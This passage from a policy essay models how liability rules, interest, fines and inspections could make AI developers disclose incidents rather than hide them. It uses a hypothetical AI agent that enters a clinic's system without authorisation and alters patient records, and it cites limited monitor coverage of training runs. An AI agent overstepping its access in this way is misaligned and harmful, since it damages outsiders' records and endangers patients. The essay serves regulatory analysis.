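If Transluce found a serious incident, its full report would go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Its published terms do not require it to inform a regulator or the people harmed. SB 53 would not require this either, because its reporting duty falls on the developer. The law's whistleblower rules also would not obviously protect an assessor who works for another organization.

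An assessor's private warning could still change the developer's legal position. Once the developer reads it, the developer has discovered the incident, so the 15-day reporting period begins if SB 53 covers the incident. If the clinic's lawyers learn that the warning exists, they could also use it as dated proof, from outside the company, of what the developer's senior people knew.

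## Combining the rules so that concealment costs more than disclosure

Under a four-year limit, the developer in the $100 million example saves $71.5 million on average by hiding its incident. A legislature could reduce that saving by changing the time limit, the detection rate, the interest on late payments or the penalty for hiding. The table gives the expected cost of hiding, in millions of dollars, at three yearly detection rates. Disclosure costs $100 million in every case.

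| Rules in force | 2% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year limit | 6.6 | 28.5 | 55.5 |
| Four-year limit, with interest | 7.7 | 33.0 | 63.2 |
| No limit | 20.0 | 55.6 | 75.8 |
| No limit, with interest | 100 | 100 | 100 |

### One change at a time

Raising the detection rate from 10% to 25% adds almost exactly as much to the cost of hiding an incident as removing the four-year limit does, because 63% of hidden incidents would then be discovered within four years instead of 33%. Raising the rate is harder, since it takes inspectors, whistleblower protections or AI agents that outsiders can trace, as GovAI's brief proposes, whereas a legislature can repeal a time limit in one sentence. But a higher detection rate also affects near misses, which repeal usually wouldn't, because near misses usually give rise to no damages claim.

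Prejudgment interest compensates a claimant for the time between the harm and the judgment. If it compounds at the developer's own discount rate of 8%, the developer gains nothing by paying late. With the four-year limit, this raises the expected cost of hiding an incident to only $33.0 million, which is $100 million times the 33% chance that the incident is discovered before the limit expires. Without the limit, the expected cost rises to the full $100 million.

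Making both changes together adds $71.5 million, compared with a total of about $31.5 million from the separate effects of each. The combined effect is larger because interest adds the most to late payments, which the time limit would have cancelled.

The bottom row relies on the model's assumption that every secret comes out eventually and that the developer is still there to pay. If only a third of secrets ever came out, hiding would cost $33 million on average, even with interest and no time limit.

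Courts rarely award interest this generously. Shapira and Zingales report that most American states cap it by statute and most courts that award it use simple interest, which doesn't compound. With no time limit, simple interest at 8% would leave the cost of hiding at about $80 million. In the DuPont cases, Ohio law also required the victims to show that they had always wanted to settle and the company never had, which a defendant can easily dispute. Shapira and Zingales would relax such conditions and have courts consider compound interest at the company's borrowing rate.

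Some damages cover losses that have not happened yet, such as a patient's lost future earnings. Interest on those damages from the day of the injury would overpay the patient, so a statute should count interest from the date of each loss.

If a legislature left the time limit and the interest unchanged, it would have to multiply the penalty for concealment by about 3.5 to make concealment cost as much as disclosure, or by 15 for a secret with a 2% detection rate. Alternatively, it could leave that penalty unchanged and charge developers who report promptly less than 28.5% of their full liability.

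California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far below the $71.5 million gain from concealment. If the state could collect a fine whenever the secret came out within four years, the fine would have to be about $250 million to offset that gain by itself. If the state had only one year, as California apparently does, the fine would have to be about $780 million.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a company that sells AI systems and decides how much to spend on making them safer. In the model, the pressure from incident reporting equals the share of incidents that reporting effectively covers multiplied by the size of the sanction. California's rule creates little pressure because it covers few incidents and carries light fines.

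### Charging less for a confession

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much to fine people who report themselves. Suppose the authorities catch one offender in five and fine her $1,000, so that anyone thinking of breaking the rule expects to pay $200. If the fine for confessing is $200 or slightly less, offenders have no reason to stay silent. Breaking the rule still costs about $200, so hardly anyone is more tempted to break it. The authorities save the cost of investigating people who have confessed, and those people no longer risk the $1,000 fine.

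For the developer in the example, the equivalent charge is just under $28.5 million. It would report the incident, but its reasons to prevent incidents would be about as weak as before. If the $100 million is the harm the incident did, the developer would still pay for little more than a quarter of it.

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the money is a penalty, so a discount does not reduce a victim's compensation. But if lawmakers applied the discount to damages, the clinic would recover about 28 cents for each dollar it lost.

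A discount also cannot restore lost business. If lost customers account for $40 million of the $100 million, hiding the incident costs $39.3 million under the four-year limit. Disclosing it would cost $40 million even with complete legal immunity, so this developer would still do slightly better by hiding it.

Kaplow and Shavell suggest that discounts in practice are often too small, and that some people do not realise what they have done or how likely the authorities are to catch them. Others know that their own incident is unusually unlikely to be detected. This last group is a problem for any flat discount, because a developer with a 2% chance of detection would report only if its bill fell below $6.6 million, while one with a 25% chance would accept $55 million. A discount designed for the average chance of detection mostly prompts reports of incidents that were likely to come out anyway.

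The discount should also shrink as evidence accumulates. A developer would get a large discount for reporting in April 2027, when the clinic suspects nothing, but a much smaller one if it waited until the clinic's technicians had traced a login to the developer's servers.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory credit for firms that disclose near misses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise concludes that reporting systems may work better with safe harbours or other incentives. It proposes mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for the businesses and people who use their models. Processing each report costs the state money, however, so Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning supports leaving out trivial incidents.

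### Searching for incidents and paying to hide them

A company that investigates itself may produce evidence of its own liability. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that strict liability for employees' crimes can therefore lead a company to police its employees less.

Suppose a search of old logs has a 5% chance of finding a $100 million incident that would otherwise come to light at a rate of 2% a year. Under the four-year limit, leaving the incident undiscovered costs the developer $6.6 million on average, while finding and reporting it costs $100 million. The search therefore adds about $4.7 million to the developer's expected costs, excluding the cost of the search itself. A multiplier for concealment doesn't help, because a developer that never searched hasn't concealed anything.

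Arlen and Kraakman's *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) proposes high penalties that fall, but not to zero, if the company monitors its staff, investigates and reports. A company that escapes liability by behaving responsibly after the event doesn't pay for all the harm its business causes, so it does too much business. An AI developer with complete immunity for reported incidents might rent out agents that do more harm than good.

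Heavier penalties can also encourage more sophisticated concealment. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) showed that the highest possible fine is not necessarily best when offenders can spend money to avoid detection. *Crime and punishment* (Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues, 2013) found that tougher punishment can increase the amount of crime, and applied its model to cartels.

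A multiplier can make a cover-up more valuable to the developer. With a multiplier of 4, hiding costs $114 million at a 10% detection rate, so the developer should disclose. But if it can reduce the rate to 2% by scattering the logs, moving the engineer to another team and sending every discussion through lawyers, hiding costs $26.4 million. The developer would then pay up to $73.6 million for the cover-up before disclosure became cheaper. Without the multiplier, the same reduction in the detection rate is worth only $21.9 million.

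Langlais's *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence* extends Malik's model and finds that the maximum fine is still efficient if offenders' efforts to hide respond more to how often the authorities punish than to how severely. Nobody has measured whether frequency or severity matters more to AI developers.

Sanchirico (2006, *Detection Avoidance*) adds that punishing a cover-up gives the offender a reason to hide the cover-up too. To deter every layer, the law would have to punish each one more heavily than the last, and no court could reliably tell them apart. Sanchirico would keep some penalties but put more effort into making concealment less effective. For example, a company gains less by shredding its documents if employees secretly keep copies in case they need something to trade with prosecutors.

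If damages accrue compound interest and liability has no time limit, a developer that spends money to delay discovery only postpones paying damages, which grow as fast as its money would have grown elsewhere. The delay helps only if the incident is never discovered or the company no longer exists when it is.

### Writing the rules into law

The most useful clause would start the limitation period only when the developer has made a complete report and told the affected people it can identify, so that the time limit rewards disclosure instead of silence.

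"Complete" is hard to define. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that Hugging Face's first automated scan after the July break-in found only a quarter of the secrets that a later analysis recovered. A statute could require the developer to disclose everything it knew or could reasonably have found, and to issue corrections promptly. If the developer first reported 40 altered entries and later found 400 in total, the other 360 patients would have two years from the correction to sue.

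The notices also need different levels of detail. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest tailoring a report's contents to whether it is for the public, for technical reproduction or for a court. The clinic's notice should list the affected records but omit instructions for getting into its database.

This clause would leave even an honest developer open to claims forever if it never discovered an incident and so could not report it. Lawmakers could keep a final cut-off on claims for incidents that a careful developer would have missed. The main objection is that courts would then have to decide, perhaps decades later, how carefully each developer had searched.

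A second clause could follow the aircraft law, GARA, and remove the cut-off's protection if the developer withheld required information. If the clause covered only knowing omissions, it would reward managers for staying ignorant, as Florida's exception does. If it covered every omission, a developer could lose its protection over a clerical error. It seems reasonable to cover only omissions that contributed to the harm and that a careful developer would have avoided.

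Honest developers would have to keep proof of their filings for as long as anyone might challenge them. Anyone buying the company would also struggle to tell whether its old liabilities had ended. The clause matters less than the first one because, if victims already have a discovery rule, a ten-year cut-off is worth only about $9 million to the developer in the example.

#### Fines that grow every day

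Lawmakers could also settle the argument over *Spectrum* by stating that a failure to report continues until the developer reports or the regulator learns the facts another way. They would need to specify whether each day adds to the fine or only extends the time to bring a case. In DuPont's case, the maximum penalty was either $16.6 million or $183.8 million, depending on the answer to that kind of question.

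With a four-year limit on damages and no limit on the fine, a fine of about $63,000 a day would close the $71.5 million gap. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be about 16 times what is needed if each day counted as a separate violation.

But growing fines can discourage a developer that has already kept quiet from confessing. After three years at $63,000 a day, it would owe about $69 million in fines, which would raise the cost of confessing from $100 million to about $169 million. Continuing to hide would cost about $119 million on average. If the state forgave the accumulated fine for a developer that came forward before anyone found out, confessing would cost $100 million and would again be cheaper than hiding.

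An honest developer could run up the same fine by misjudging whether an incident was reportable. Pausing the fine while the regulator answers its written question would reduce that risk. The regulator might still face the flood of filings that Keller and Heckman feared.

#### Higher damages after a cover-up

California's AB 218, a 2019 law on childhood sexual assault, lets a victim recover up to three times her damages if the assault resulted from a cover-up, which the law defines as a concerted effort to hide evidence of such assaults. It is an imperfect model for AI incidents. The patients who took the wrong drugs in 2028 and 2029 could argue that the developer's secrecy caused their injuries, but the clinic could not, because the agent damaged its records before anyone hid anything. Silence alone also might not count as a concerted effort.

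An AI law could instead raise damages whenever the developer knew of the incident and missed the reporting deadline. Claimants would still have to prove that somebody sufficiently senior knew. An honest developer would have to fight that allegation in many ordinary lawsuits, and the extra damages would attract more such lawsuits. Hylton and Miceli's warning about multiplying civil damages applies here. Paying the extra money into a public fund would weaken the incentive to sue, but also give victims less reason to prove the cover-up.

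Multiplied damages may be hard to insure as well. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that AB 218's extra damages are punitive, so a public school district did not have to pay them. California also bars insurance against punitive damages, which means a start-up might have to pay the multiplied part from its own assets.

#### Records that outlast the claims

None of these clauses works if the developer is allowed to delete the evidence before anyone sues. Keeping records for six years is not enough if people can sue for ten, and no fixed retention period is sure to be long enough if the time limit starts only when the developer reports the incident.

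Keeping every log for decades would be expensive, and risky for the people whose private data the logs contain. A law could let developers delete routine logs after a year or two, provided they had searched them for incidents. Once someone found or suspected an incident, the developer would have to keep the records of it until the last possible claim expired. Developers would object to the cost of the searches, which would also miss some incidents. *Deviant Machines* reports that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its disclosed cases.

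Courts can respond to missing records by letting the jury assume they were damaging. In the DuPont litigation, the company's leading PFOA toxicologist had destroyed his notes, and the judge ruled that the jury should draw inferences against the company. Shapira and Zingales think the judge's order to recover another scientist's deleted files also mattered. The files revealed that the head of an official review team had originally favoured a safe limit for PFOA of one part per billion, rather than the 150 the team settled on.

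Sanchirico points out that adverse inferences are a weak punishment. At worst, the developer loses a case it might have lost anyway if it had kept the missing documents. Storing a sealed copy of each incident file with an independent custodian would be more useful, because that copy would survive if the developer deleted its own.

### Developers that cannot pay

A penalty greater than a company's total worth has no more effect than a penalty equal to it. If the developer is worth $150 million, a multiplier of 3.5 on a $100 million incident has the same effect as a multiplier of 1.5. Hiding the incident under a four-year limit would then cost the developer about $43 million, which is still less than disclosing it would cost.

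The company can also become poorer while it keeps the secret. Shapira and Zingales warn that it can pay out large dividends before it has to pay damages, and suggest that judges restrict dividends and share buybacks in such cases even before they establish liability. DuPont moved the unit that handled PFOA into a new company, Chemours, shortly before it lost the first test trial. The judge made clear that this would not necessarily protect DuPont from liability.

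Compulsory insurance would help victims get paid. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes affirmative cover for AI agents, with government backstops and a mutual insurer owned by frontier developers for the largest disasters. It would also have insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, which would make the cause harder to hide. But insurance gives a developer a reason to disclose an incident only if hiding it would raise the developer's premium or forfeit its cover. If the insurer could then refuse to pay the clinic, the penalty would fall on the victim, so a statute should make the insurer pay first and recover the money from the developer.

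In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) considers no-fault compensation, which pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. A no-fault fund could pay the clinic after the developer had closed, but the clinic would still have to know that an AI agent had altered its records.

### One package for the clinic's case

These rules could fit together as follows:

- The developer reports any unauthorised entry by its agent into an outsider's system, including near misses, within 15 days of when it knew or should have known. It also tells the people affected.
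- Their claims expire two years after it tells them. A final cut-off protects only developers that reported or could not reasonably have known.
- Damages carry compound interest at the developer's borrowing rate.
- If the developer knew and missed the deadline, it pays double damages. The extra half goes into a fund for victims of developers that cannot pay.
- A fine of $10,000 a day runs until the developer reports. The state forgives it if the developer comes forward before anyone finds out.
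- The developer keeps incident files until the last claim expires, carries insurance and lets inspectors search samples of its logs.

The daily fine is mainly for near misses. If publicity about a near miss would cost the developer $5 million and concealed near misses had a 2% detection rate, a fine of about $5,500 a day would make reporting worthwhile, so $10,000 a day leaves some margin.

Suppose the developer follows these rules and tells the clinic on 20 April 2027. The clinic spends $200,000 correcting the 400 entries that spring, and the developer reimburses it. Neither patient takes the wrong drug. The developer pays no fine, and the clinic's right to sue ends in April 2029.

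If the developer says nothing until the audit on 30 June 2030, the clinic and both injured patients can still sue. At 8% interest, the clinic's $200,000 has grown to about $258,000. The developer owes the clinic double that amount, and owes the patients double damages too. The fine has run for 1,160 days since the 27 April 2027 deadline and totals $11.6 million.

The next table shows the expected cost of hiding the $100 million incident under the package, without the daily fine. Figures are in millions of dollars, and the detection rate is 10% unless the row gives another.

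| Situation | Four-year limit | Package |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 28.5 | 200 |
| $40 million of the cost is lost business | 39.3 | 142 |
| Victims can prove knowledge in half of cases | 28.5 | 150 |
| The developer has a 5% yearly chance of closing | 26.2 | 133 |
| Only a third of secrets ever come out | 9.5 | 67 |
| 2% detection rate and 5% chance of closing | 6.0 | 57 |

In the last two rows, hiding an incident still costs less than disclosing it. With double damages and interest, a developer that might close has reason to disclose only if, in a given year, its secret is more likely to come out than the company is to fail. The inspectors are therefore essential, because without them a start-up with a well-hidden incident could ignore the rest of the package.

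### The case for a simpler law

A legislature could enact the notice rule, compound interest and log inspections without the double damages and daily fines. Victims could then sue in time without proving what managers knew or intended. The developer would not face a fine of $11.6 million over an incident that cost the clinic $200,000, which judges might refuse to enforce as disproportionate. Smaller penalties would also reduce the danger, described by Malik and Sanchirico, that developers will spend money on hiding incidents.

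The simpler law would have much of the same effect. At a 25% detection rate, abolishing the limit raises the cost of hiding an incident to $75.8 million, and compound interest raises it to $100 million. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a small team could inspect them all. Inspections would also find incidents that the developers had missed, which no penalty for concealment can do. The AI incidents of 2026 offer little support for a more elaborate law, because embarrassment and product launches explain why developers stayed silent in the known cases better than any legal deadline does.

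The weakness of this combination is that it leaves no margin. A developer that expects some secrets never to come out, or that worries about losing customers, would still prefer to hide incidents. Uncovering near misses would depend entirely on the inspectors.

Random inspections would at least show how serious that weakness is. Inspectors could choose logs at random and count the incidents that developers knew about but didn't report. This would give the legislature its first real estimate of how much developers hide, which it could use to decide whether it needed a multiplier.
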